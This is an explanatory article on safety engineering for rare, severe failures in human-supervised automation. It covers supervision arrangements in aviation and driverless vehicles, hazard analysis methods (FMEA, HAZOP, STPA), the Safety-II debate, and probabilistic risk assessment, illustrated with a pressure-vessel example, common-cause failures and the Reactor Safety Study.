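# Safety engineering for human-supervised automation whose failures are rare and severe

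## High-consequence systems and the people who supervise them

Safety engineering is the work of finding out how a system can hurt people and making that harm less likely or less severe. One branch deals with automated systems that people supervise and whose serious failures are very rare but can kill many people at once. It has covered airliners, air traffic control, nuclear reactors and chemical plants for decades, and driverless cars more recently.

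Engineers call such machines high-consequence systems. *Human factors in high consequence manufacturing systems*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, uses the term for any system with the potential for severe or catastrophic accidents. This broad category includes nuclear plants, airlines, dams and large-scale food processing. The textbook chapter *Reliability Engineering for High-Consequence Systems* instead defines them by cost, as systems whose failure would be so severe that preventing it is almost always worth the expense. Engineers still consider cost, but they can easily justify measures that would seem extravagant in other systems.

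In supervised automation, a machine does the task and a person watches it, approves its actions or takes over. On an airliner, the autopilot and autothrottle hold course and speed while the pilots watch the instruments. In a chemical plant, a controller adjusts a valve to keep a tank at the right pressure while an operator follows the readings from a control room. On a motorway, a lane-keeping system steers and brakes while the driver sits ready to take over.

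Designers usually automate individual tasks and rarely a whole machine. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) therefore classifies automation task by task, according to what it leaves to the pilot. Assistive automation helps with a task it could not do alone. Supervised automation can do the task, but the pilot must monitor it throughout and be able to do the task instead. Alternative automation does not need monitoring while it runs, but it may not work in all conditions. Autonomous automation gives the pilot no way to do the task, so it must handle every condition it can encounter. The FAA uses "supervised" narrowly; in its wider sense, the word also covers automation where people approve actions beforehand, take over when alerted, or help remotely.

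### What the supervisor does

An account published by HFES, the professional society for human factors research, divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a person can intervene only with enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to change it. They are writing about AI systems, but the same condition holds for any machine. The supervisor's understanding, control and available time all depend on how the supervision is arranged.

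**Approving each action.** Under what pilots call management by consent, the automation cannot act until the supervisor agrees. The supervisor can take as long to decide as the process can safely wait, which may be hours in a plant but almost no time on a landing approach. They see the proposed action and whatever the displays show that could help them check it. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for this arrangement, chiefly because it kept the pilots in control. Under high workload or time pressure, the preference shifted towards management by exception, in which the automation may start actions on its own. These preferences do not establish which arrangement is safer. In the same survey, 78.2 per cent of the pilots reported that automation had surprised them at some point.

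When a supervisor's role is to watch and intervene, the automation acts first and the person has to notice when it goes wrong. They can intervene only between the first visible sign of trouble and the point after which no action helps, and designers cannot guarantee how long that will be. Continuous displays give the supervisor plenty of information, but it may not be useful. Long, uneventful watching also causes lapses of attention.

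*Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) describes a February 2009 accident in which a Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam with a failed radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground. The crew knew about the failure but did not realise that the bad readings were also reaching the autothrottle, which then gave too little thrust. They were looking at the right information, but the cockpit display used the same label for two different autothrottle behaviours, so it was consistent with both a normal approach and a fatal one. The crew would have expected the harmless behaviour. The aircraft stalled and they could not recover it.

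**Taking over on request.** *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers lane-keeping systems that drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. While the system is on, it has to handle every situation, including its own failures. When it nears its limits because of roadworks, bad weather or a motorway exit, it issues a "transition demand", a signal for the driver to take the wheel. Any built-in screen the driver was using for something else switches off at that moment. If the driver does not respond, the system carries out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which can stop the car.

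The driver in this arrangement may begin with almost no knowledge of the road ahead and has to understand it within the transition period. The regulation therefore requires the system to react by itself when a collision is so close that only hard braking (5 metres per second squared or more) can prevent it.

**Assisting remotely.** Driverless taxis and trucks have nobody on board to take over, so their operators employ people in distant offices. Replying for the driverless trucking company Aurora, Interiano (2026) told US senator Edward Markey that its remote staff can give only information or advice (*Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The truck has to stay safe even if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway. May Mobility's remote staff also approve manoeuvres that the vehicle's software proposes outside its normal limits, according to the company's letter to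 Markey.

Waymo's remote agents answer questions from the cars' software rather than watch the road. *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet had grown to about 4,000 by October, according to Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026). An agent joins in the middle of a situation, with the software's question and whatever images or sound the car sends. Waymo gives the median one-way network delay as 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. The human answer takes much longer. Waymo's letter to Markey puts the average wait at "a matter of seconds", and a car at 35 mph travels about 16 metres every second.

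Remote advice therefore does not protect against a sudden collision. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes a Waymo car in Santa Monica that was travelling at 17 mph when it braked and hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The remote agent became involved after the collision, calling 911 and later giving directions for moving the car to the kerb.

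Remote staff can give bad advice even when the car is stationary. On 12 January 2026, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The software sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles passed the same bus. All seven companies in an inquiry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey had given assurances that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* treats the case as evidence against them. It is a single case and the NTSB's findings are preliminary, but the car had stopped correctly and drove on because of the agent's wrong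 answer. None of the seven companies would disclose how often its remote staff step in, so outsiders cannot judge how much the vehicles depend on them.

Remote driving is a different job from remote assistance. Tesla's letter to Markey allows operators to steer a stuck car themselves as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a network delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car moves 1.3 metres at 10 mph and nearly 9 metres at 65 mph. California has now written the distinction between the two jobs into law. Senate Bill 1246 was signed on 30 September 2026, and most of its duties start in July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Infobae reports that the law requires remote drivers to work in the United States and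 hold an American licence. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists remote assistance among the topics that the original texts left out.

Supervisors can be late or wrong in many ways, but engineers keep them because a person can sometimes rescue a system from a situation its designers never imagined. Feary and Roth give the example of the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. An earthquake and tsunami cut all electrical power across several reactor units, and the operators could no longer monitor or control the cooling. The written procedures no longer applied, so the operators ran sensors off car batteries to find out what state the plant was in, which no designer had planned for.

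### A pressure vessel and its protections

The calculations are easier to explain with a much simpler plant, a closed steel tank that holds gas under pressure. *Predictable Safety in the Control of High Consequence Systems*, another Sandia paper, traces the danger of many industrial systems to the accidental release of large amounts of energy. The gas in a full tank stores energy that could be released this way.

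Gas flows into a pressure vessel through a feed valve. An automatic controller reads the pressure and opens or closes that valve to keep it steady. If the pressure climbs past a set limit, an alarm sounds in the control room, and an operator is supposed to shut off the feed. If the pressure keeps climbing, a relief valve, held shut by a spring, opens under the force of the gas and vents it to a safe place. If the relief valve also fails to open, the vessel may burst.

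Each of the basic terms of a safety assessment has a counterpart in this plant:

- A **hazard** is a state of the system that can lead to an accident under some conditions. Excess pressure is a hazard. On most occasions it will end with nothing worse than an alarm.
- An **initiating event** is the first departure from normal operation in a sequence that can end in an accident, such as the controller jamming the feed valve open.
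- A **barrier** is anything, human or technical, that can stop the sequence before the accident. The vessel has two, the operator's response to the alarm and the relief valve.
- **Exposure** is the amount of operation over which analysts count events. For aircraft it may be flights and for cars miles. Ten such vessels running for five years make fifty vessel-years.
- The **failure rate** is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. Multiplied by the exposure, it gives the number of failures to expect.
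- The **probability of failure on demand** is the chance that a barrier fails when the plant needs it.

Engineers also treat the operator as a barrier in practice. Guidance from Los Alamos National Laboratory on protective instruments covers operators' responses to alarms as well as the hardware. In the analysis of process plants that LIMSWiki's *Safety engineering* describes, engineers list what could go wrong with each component and look for a detectable condition, such as high pressure, that can trigger the protection.

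A failure rate is a suitable measure for the controller, which runs all the time, so a fault soon shows up in the pressure. The relief valve sits idle for months or years, and one that has rusted shut looks much like a working one until the pressure rises. Engineers therefore want to know the probability that the valve will fail when it is needed.

### Why risk is more than probability times harm

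In *System Safety*, Fairley, Pyster and Squires describe the discipline as limiting the hazards that could lead to an accident, and they rate each possible accident by its severity and probability. The obvious way to combine the two is to multiply them. If one system kills one person every year and another kills a thousand people once in a thousand years on average, both have one expected death a year, so they are equally bad by that measure.

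There are two reasons to doubt it, one of which concerns the harm. Aviation analysts often place each risk in a grid, with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. Mauro and Barshi, whose criticism Feary and Roth report, point out that the cells look evenly spaced, but some catastrophes, such as the loss of an entire ecosystem, do not fit an even scale. If a thousand people die separately over a thousand years, the town and its hospital survive and the company can change its practices after each death, but a single disaster may destroy the town and hospital and leave the company no chance to change.

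The other concerns the probability. The company that loses one person a year will know its accident rate fairly well within a decade or two. Nobody has observed the once-in-a-thousand-years figure; it comes out of an analysis, and the analysis may be wrong. Say the analysts are 90 per cent sure that the yearly probability of a disaster is 1 in 10,000, and allow a 10 per cent chance that they have overlooked something and it is really 1 in 100. The average is then

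0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109,

or about 1 in 900. That is eleven times their favoured estimate, and over nine-tenths of it comes from the case they think unlikely.

This is still probability times harm, done properly, but the result now depends on the 10 per cent, which is a guess about the analysts' own ignorance. Had they guessed 1 per cent, the average would have been about 1 in 5,000. Feary and Roth add that estimates of the human contribution to risk are often optimistic, and that the grid is coarse. In the American aviation scale they reproduce, "extremely remote" covers everything from one in ten million per operation or flight hour down to one in a billion, so two risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of a hundred. Regulators do set numerical targets for such events, but a single number can hide how little anyone knows about the risk. This is partly why the strong preference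 for prevention in high-consequence systems makes sense. A second relief valve may be worth buying even when the best estimate is that one is enough.

### The shortage of failures

Ordinary quality control relies on frequent failures. A factory that makes a million bolts a week finds faulty ones all the time, so its engineers can change the process on Monday and know by Friday whether the change worked. High-consequence systems have almost no failures to learn from. The owner of a pressure vessel may run it for forty years without a burst and still not know whether the design was good or the vessel was lucky to survive. Checking the parts one at a time does not solve this problem, since most of the 75 fatal accidents in the world's commercial jet fleet between 2003 and 2012 involved no major component failure, according to Boeing figures that Feary and Roth cite.

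## Finding dangerous failures before they happen

Engineers who have almost no accidents to study can still study a system's design. Before anyone builds the system, they can use its drawings, specifications and operating procedures to work out how it could hurt someone.

### Starting from a part or a deviation

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts work through a description of the system's design part by part. In a long table, they record how each part could fail, what might cause the failure and what it would do to the rest of the system. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. One row covers the switch from automatic to manual braking. A software defect could make the switch fail,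 and the car might then crash.

Analysts usually score the rows to decide what to work on first. Sulaman and colleagues rate the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the failure and the difficulty of catching it beforehand, each from 1 to 5, and multiply the three numbers. The braking switch gets 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 out of a possible 125. An attacker posing as one of the car's sensors gets 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, although the severity is the same.

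A severe risk and a minor one can get the same score. Suppose the relief valve on a pressure vessel may have rusted shut. It might get 5 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 5 for difficulty of detection, because nobody can see the rust. The product is 50. A gauge that drifts and spoils the occasional batch could get 2, 5 and 5, which also gives 50. Analysts using FMEA also trace each effect to a single cause, so they can overlook accidents that require two failures together. Fault trees help to find these accidents because they show how failures combine.

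In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of five or six people from different disciplines considers how the plant could depart from its design specification. For the pressure vessel, they would discuss deviations such as more flow than intended, no flow and reverse flow, and look for the causes and consequences of each. They would soon trace "more flow" to a jammed feed valve. "Reverse flow" might lead them to consider gas running back into the supply line, which someone thinking only about broken parts could miss. The team produces a list of deviations with their causes and consequences, and identifies the parts of the design that need a closer look.

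### An accident without a broken part

Some accidents happen even though every part does what its specification requires. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes one such case, the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft slowed its descent with engines that had to be shut off as soon as it landed, to avoid damage. Sensitive sensors on its legs signalled the touchdown.

The same sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded on the way down. This was normal, but the software's requirements left it out, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running yet. The software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered a landing and shut the engines off 40 metres above the surface. The lander sent back no data from its descent, so this is a reconstruction, but it shows how the design could destroy the spacecraft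 without any part breaking, and how the legs, sensors, engines and software could all have passed separate tests.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built an accident model called STAMP around cases like this. In STAMP, accidents happen when nothing keeps the behaviour of the whole system within safe limits. Possible reasons include a broken part, a missing requirement, a misleading signal, or two controllers that each work properly but give conflicting commands. Thomas (2024) draws the lander as a control loop in *STPA Introduction*. The software received a touchdown signal in the air, updated its stored state to "on the ground", and sent the command that would have been right after landing.

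### STPA on a pressure vessel

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from this model. The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, which for the pressure vessel might be deaths and the destruction of the plant. They then list the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. Here, the hazards include pressure exceeding what the vessel can hold and gas escaping where people are working.

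A cause such as "relief valve stuck" does not belong on this list of hazards. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who write down causes this early tend to overlook less obvious ones. They recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. The analysts then turn each hazard into a design constraint, such as "the pressure must stay below the vessel's limit."

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. The vessel with its gas is at the bottom. The automatic controller is above it, and it moves the feed valve and receives a pressure reading. The operator is above the controller, can shut off the feed, and gets feedback from a gauge and an alarm. The managers who write the operator's procedures could go at the top.

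In a drawing of the control system, an arrow from the operator to the valve means only that the operator can send a command, and the valve may not respond. The drawing can still reveal a flaw immediately, such as a controller and an alarm that use the same pressure sensor. If that sensor sticks at a normal reading, the controller will keep letting gas in and the alarm will stay silent.

The third step is to work out when each command would be unsafe. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the table applies them to the operator's command to shut the feed. Suppose that the operator holds down a button while a motor closes the valve, and that the gas is nitrogen, some of which flows on to a tank of flammable liquid to keep air out.

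| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The operator does not give it | The pressure passes the alarm limit and the feed stays open |
| The operator gives it in the wrong situation | The pressure is normal, and without fresh nitrogen air gets into the flammable tank |
| The operator gives it too early, too late or out of order | The feed closes only after the pressure has passed the vessel's limit |
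| The operator stops too soon or continues too long | The operator lets go of the button before the valve has closed |

The relief valve is no reason to remove any of these rows, because analysts using STPA assume the worst case, in which the valve may fail too. The row about the flammable tank, however, leads to neither of the two hazards on the list. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to go back in such cases and consider adding a hazard, which here would be that the nitrogen supply falls too low to keep air out.

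In the last step, the analysts ask why each unsafe command might be given, for example why an operator would leave the feed open while the pressure climbs. In STPA, every controller, human or machine, acts on a "process model", which for a person is their picture of what the plant is doing. That picture can be wrong because the feedback is false or late, because the person misreads or ignores it, or because the designers never provided any.

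Suppose the operator presses the button and a lamp marked "feed shut" comes on. The lamp only shows that the button was pressed, and the valve has jammed half open. The pressure keeps rising, but the operator is sure the gas is shut off, decides the gauge must be faulty, and waits. An FMEA would probably have listed the jammed valve, and a HAZOP the excess flow. The STPA scenario adds why the operator fails as a barrier, and it suggests a cheap fix, which is to connect the lamp to a sensor on the valve. The crew of the Boeing 737 near Amsterdam had a similar problem with a label that could mean two different autothrottle behaviours.

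The analysts also look for cases in which the right command has no effect, such as when the wire between the button and the motor is broken. Much of this step depends on their imagination. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for the step, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly to help reviewers look for gaps.

### People as controllers

In the basic method, analysts represent a person in the diagram much as they represent a piece of software. This makes people easy to include, but it gives analysts little help in understanding why a tired or hurried operator ignores an alarm. Leveson supervised two MIT theses that tried to provide more help.

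Stringfellow's *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors* (2010) provides guidewords that prompt analysts to consider the setting in which people work. Stringfellow includes missing feedback, unclear roles, and optimistic judgements of risk among the factors behind accidents. Stringfellow was especially concerned that a company may start with a safe design and drift towards riskier operation under pressure to perform, which an analysis of the original design will not show.

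Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, breaks a human controller's response into stages. The analyst considers whether the information is available, whether the person detects it, how it changes their picture of the process, how they choose an action and how they carry it out. In the pressure vessel example, this separates an operator who never heard the alarm from one who heard it and took it for another false alarm, which matters because a louder alarm would help only the first.

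Operators who understand a situation correctly may still be unable to act on it. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner landing on a very wet runway. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the ground but are dangerous in the air, so the software blocked them until it detected signs of a landing, such as weight on the wheels and fast-spinning wheels. The wheels skated over the water, and those signs did not appear in time. The pilots could not turn on the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. The designers' safeguard against one pilot error had also blocked an action the pilots needed.

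### What the methods find on the same system

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. Two studies from outside MIT had more mixed results.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, gave 21 students at the University of Stuttgart the same three systems to analyse: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students, randomly assigned to three groups of seven, applied FMEA, fault tree analysis and STPA. They found the methods about equally easy to understand and use. With STPA they identified more distinct software safety requirements but needed more time. This supports the claim that STPA finds more, at least for software, and goes against the claim that it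 takes less time. Experienced analysts might be faster. The experiment also measured only the number of requirements, and a longer list may still omit the one that would prevent a disaster.

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on the car's collision avoidance system. One researcher had already analysed it with STPA and found 22 hazards. A second, who did not look at those results, used FMEA and found 21. By their estimate, the two analyses took about the same time. The table that matches the two lists contains 30 distinct hazards:

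| Who found the hazard | Number |
|---|---|
| Only the STPA analyst | 11 |
| Both analysts | 11 |
| Only the FMEA analyst | 8 |

(A diagram in the same paper gives 9, 13 and 8. The difference seems to arise because two of the shared STPA hazards each correspond to two rows of the FMEA.)

Only the FMEA analyst found eight of the hazards, which contradicts the claim that STPA always catches everything the older methods do. But each method had only one analyst, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industrial experience, and the STPA analyst had about five years in safety research.

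Neither analyst found any hazards involving human error. The system warns the driver, waits for a response and lets the driver override the automatic brakes, so there were human errors to look for, even though Sulaman and colleagues suggest that it has little human input. The method has a place for the human controller, but this did not ensure that the analyst used it.

Sulaman and colleagues also review earlier comparisons that favoured STPA. In one, analysts found 19 safety requirements missing from the official documents for a new air traffic procedure. That is a substantial result, but Sulaman and colleagues point out that people involved in developing STPA had carried out the earlier comparisons between it and methods such as FMEA.

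### Learning from what goes right

Some safety researchers think this effort concentrates too much on failure. In a 2014 book, Erik Hollnagel called the usual approach Safety-I and described its aim as having as few things as possible go wrong. His alternative, Safety-II, aims for as many things as possible to go right. People constantly adjust their work to the circumstances, and Hollnagel wants organisations to understand those adjustments because they usually keep the system working. Supporters of high-reliability organisation theory also focus on success, studying organisations with unusually few accidents and recommending their practices to others.

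Leveson, in *Safety-III*, considers "going right" too vague to guide anyone. A chemical plant that meets its daily production quota may also release more toxic waste, which leaves its neighbours worse off even though more has gone right. She also calls Safety-I a caricature, because practically every industry tries to prevent accidents before they happen.

Her objection about evidence matters more for rare failures. An operator who skips a step a hundred times without harm may conclude that skipping it is safe, when it is safe only under the conditions so far. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before it gave a patient a massive overdose. The overdose resulted from a design flaw combined with a gradual change in how operators used the machine.

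Leveson argues against high-reliability theory on the grounds that reliability and safety are different properties. A gun that fires every time is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping mall, but not equally safe. She adds that organisations that followed the theory's principles closely have had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, and cites the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Two disasters are weak evidence against the principles, because one would also need to know how many organisations follow them and how their accident rates compare with those of similar organisations that do not.

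Hollnagel partly answers the objection about evidence in a passage of his book that Leveson quotes. He wants investigators to reconstruct everyday, successful work first, and then look for "how performance variability, alone or in combination, could lead to loss of control". On this view, investigators find the ingredients of the accident in normal work. He also warns that an organisation cannot simply suppress variation, because good outcomes depend on it too.

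Leveson replies that investigators already know how things go right, for example that a car stops when the driver presses the brake. This is convincing for brakes, but one of her own cases suggests it is less true of people. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before an operation. The nurse had never given it before similar operations, and no harm had resulted, but this type of surgery was new and required it. Nobody had told the nurse, and everyone involved thought someone else was responsible. Investigators could not have explained the omission without knowing what the nurse did on an ordinary day.

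Observing normal work can improve a hazard analysis. A week in the control room might show that operators routinely silence the pressure alarm, which an analyst would never learn from the drawings. But observation will not show what happens at a pressure the vessel has never reached. An analyst has to work that out from the design, and Leveson says the Safety-II literature offers no technique for doing so. The evidence for her own newer methods is also limited. She cites the fall in airline accidents, but much of that fall happened under conventional safety engineering, which used the chain-of-events thinking she wants to move beyond.

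### No proof that the list is complete

None of these methods can prove that the analysts have found every hazard. Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds of unsafe control action as "provably complete", but this applies only to the categories, and the analyst still has to think of the situations in which a command is dangerous. An analyst who did not know about the flammable tank next to the pressure vessel would have had no reason to worry about shutting off the nitrogen.

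The analyst also decides where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the motion of the ferries triggered the device, and the cars were stuck on board until enough tow trucks arrived. To foresee this, the people who chose the device would have had to consider ferry travel as part of the system.

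The overlap between two independent analyses gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. In the collision avoidance study, the FMEA analyst found 11 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list, or half. The FMEA list has 19 distinct hazards once duplicates are merged, so if this analyst also found about half of all hazards, the total would be about 38. The two analysts found 30 between them, which leaves about eight that neither found.

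The estimate is crude. It may be too low because some hazards are hard for anyone to see, or too high because the two methods direct attention to different places, which reduces the overlap. A second analysis is still useful, because a small overlap is a sign that the first list was far from complete. A large overlap doesn't prove that the list is nearly complete, since both analysts may have the same blind spots.

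Engineers can protect a system against some causes of failure they haven't identified. A relief valve opens when the pressure is too high, whether the feed valve jammed, a fire heated the tank or something happened that nobody had listed. But it doesn't protect against a different hazard, such as too little nitrogen in the tank next door. If analysts leave that hazard off their list of hazards, any accident probability they calculate from the list will be based on the assumption that it can't happen.

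## Calculating the probability of an accident that has not occurred

A company with ten pressure vessels may never see one burst, but its staff will see controllers jam and find relief valves rusted shut. In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts use these common failures to calculate the probability of the rare one. They split the accident into a sequence of events, measure or estimate how likely each event is, and multiply the probabilities.

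### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree begins with an initiating event and runs forward in time. At each barrier it splits into one branch where the barrier works and one where it fails, and every path ends in an outcome. A fault tree begins with an unwanted event, such as the failure of a barrier, and works backwards through its possible causes.

A fault tree combines causes through AND gates and OR gates. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) gives the example of two open valves side by side in a fluid line. Both have to close by mistake before the flow stops, so their failures meet at an AND gate, and analysts multiply the two probabilities. If one valve were behind the other, either could stop the flow, so their failures would meet at an OR gate, where analysts add the probabilities if they are small.

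Fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of an event tree. For the pressure vessel, for example, the event tree has a branch for the operator failing to shut off the feed. A fault tree for that branch would include a silent alarm, an operator who misses the alarm and a shut-off valve that sticks. The company may have no record of how often this shutdown fails, but it can find out how often alarms and valves fail.

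### Three numbers for the pressure vessel

Suppose that the controller jams the feed valve open 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average. The operator misses the alarm with probability 0.1. This is a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions, and it is usually harder to pin down than a figure for hardware. The relief valve has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01. The event tree then has three paths:

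| Path after the controller jams | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| The operator shuts off the feed | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.09 |
| The operator misses the alarm and the relief valve opens | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| The operator misses the alarm, the relief valve stays shut and the vessel bursts | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The vessel is expected to burst 0.0001 times a year, or an average of once every 10,000 years. In each product, the first number is a rate per year and the others are probabilities per demand, so the result is also a rate per year.

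The company can check the hardware figures with a modest amount of data. Ten vessels running for ten years should produce about ten jammed controllers, and a workshop that tests 1,000 relief valves should find about ten stuck. But the company would need 100,000 vessel-years of operation to see ten bursts.

If a vessel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting each year, the average wait for a burst is 10,000 years. No vessel will last that long, and *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls such an average a theoretical concept. The rate is useful for calculating what to expect over a realistic period or from a realistic number of vessels. One vessel has a 0.4 per cent chance of bursting in 40 years, and a country with 1,000 vessels should expect a burst about every ten years.

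### One sensor, two failures

Analysts can multiply these numbers only if each one is correct for the situation in which it applies. The operator's 0.1 has to be the chance of missing the alarm when the controller has jammed, which may differ from the chance on an ordinary day.

Suppose that the controller and the alarm share a pressure sensor, as in the STPA example, and that 5 per cent of the controller's failures come from that sensor sticking at a normal reading. The operator then hears nothing and fails with probability 1. Analysts have to calculate the two cases separately:

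- Stuck sensor: 0.1 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.00005
- Any other controller failure: 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000095

The total is 0.000145, or 1.45 in 10,000. One-twentieth of the controller's failures now cause about a third of the bursts. More operator training cannot prevent these bursts, because even an operator who never missed an alarm would get no warning of them. Giving the alarm its own sensor would bring the rate back to 1 in 10,000, if nothing disables both sensors together.

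The stuck sensor, which also starts the accident here, is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several barriers at once. Components can fail from a common cause when they share something, such as a design, a maintenance crew or a room that can flood. Engineers often install spare components so that one can fail without harm, but Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that common causes can defeat this redundancy.

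In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) shows how large an error can result from assuming that failures are independent. The Fukushima nuclear complex had 13 backup diesel generators. If each independently had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion. The 2011 tsunami disabled 12 at once. Raju also describes a 1966 assessment in which General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure in one of its reactors at one in a million per year. The company reasoned that three major subsystems would each fail only once in a hundred years and multiplied the three probabilities, which is correct only if no single event can disable two of the subsystems.

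Reactor designers had a reason to assume that failures were independent. Leveson (2003) explains in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* that the protection systems and the physical barriers worked on different physical principles, so the same fault was unlikely to affect them all. Replacing physical devices with software removes this reason, because two computers running the same program will produce the same error when they receive the same input.

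### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to include common causes in the calculation is the beta-factor model, which applies to a group of similar components. Analysts assume that a fraction β (beta) of each component's failures come from causes that disable the whole group, and that the rest affect one component at a time. If a relief valve fails on demand with probability Q, the probability that two such valves both fail is

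βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this comes to 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108. Without common causes it would be 0.0001. The second valve therefore reduces the probability of failure by a factor of about nine, when the company might have expected a hundred. A third valve would reduce it only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, because almost all of the remaining probability comes from common causes. To improve much further, the company has to lower β, for instance by buying valves from different manufacturers.

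Joint failures are often too rare for engineers to measure β. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, includes a method for estimating β by scoring experts' answers to a checklist about design and maintenance. The model is crude because a common cause might disable only two valves out of four. More detailed models use a separate fraction for each number of components that fail together.

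### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) was the first comprehensive assessment of this kind for nuclear power plants. The Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, for the task in 1972 (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The work took three years and about four million dollars.

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after the chain reaction stops, so the core of a reactor that has been shut down can still melt if the cooling fails. American commercial reactors of the types in the study had run for only about 200 reactor-years, and none had melted its fuel. Rasmussen's team therefore used failures of pumps, pipes, valves and operators to calculate a core melt rate of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors they expected by about 1980, this meant a 1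 in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

The team then used weather records and census data to calculate deaths. They estimated that 100 reactors had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many people in an American population centre. They gave the probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

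Lewis and colleagues reviewed the study for the NRC in 1977 and 1978. They could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure the uncertainty was larger than a factor of five. They blamed sparse data, poor statistics and the treatment of common-cause failures.

In one example, Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they enter the core, would all fail. They had a figure of 1 in 10,000 for one rod. If the rods failed independently, the probability would be one in a trillion. If all three failed in 1 per cent of the cases where one did, it would be one in a million. The team multiplied these two bounds and took the square root, which gave one in a billion.

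Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the lower bound absurdly low and saw no reason why the true value should lie midway between the bounds on a scale of powers of ten. The ordinary average of the two bounds is about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher than the midpoint on that scale.

They preferred a later analysis by NRC staff, who had found a real failure. During a test at a German reactor of American design, the whole rapid-shutdown system had turned out not to work. This was one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault stays hidden for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is out of order when the reactor needs it is roughly

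1/659 × 2/52 = 0.00006.

That was four to five times the estimate in WASH-1400. It rests on a single failure, but at least the failure happened.

The study also made errors that overstated the risk. Rasmussen's team could not quantify operators' ability to improvise during an accident, so they left it out of the calculation. In January 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

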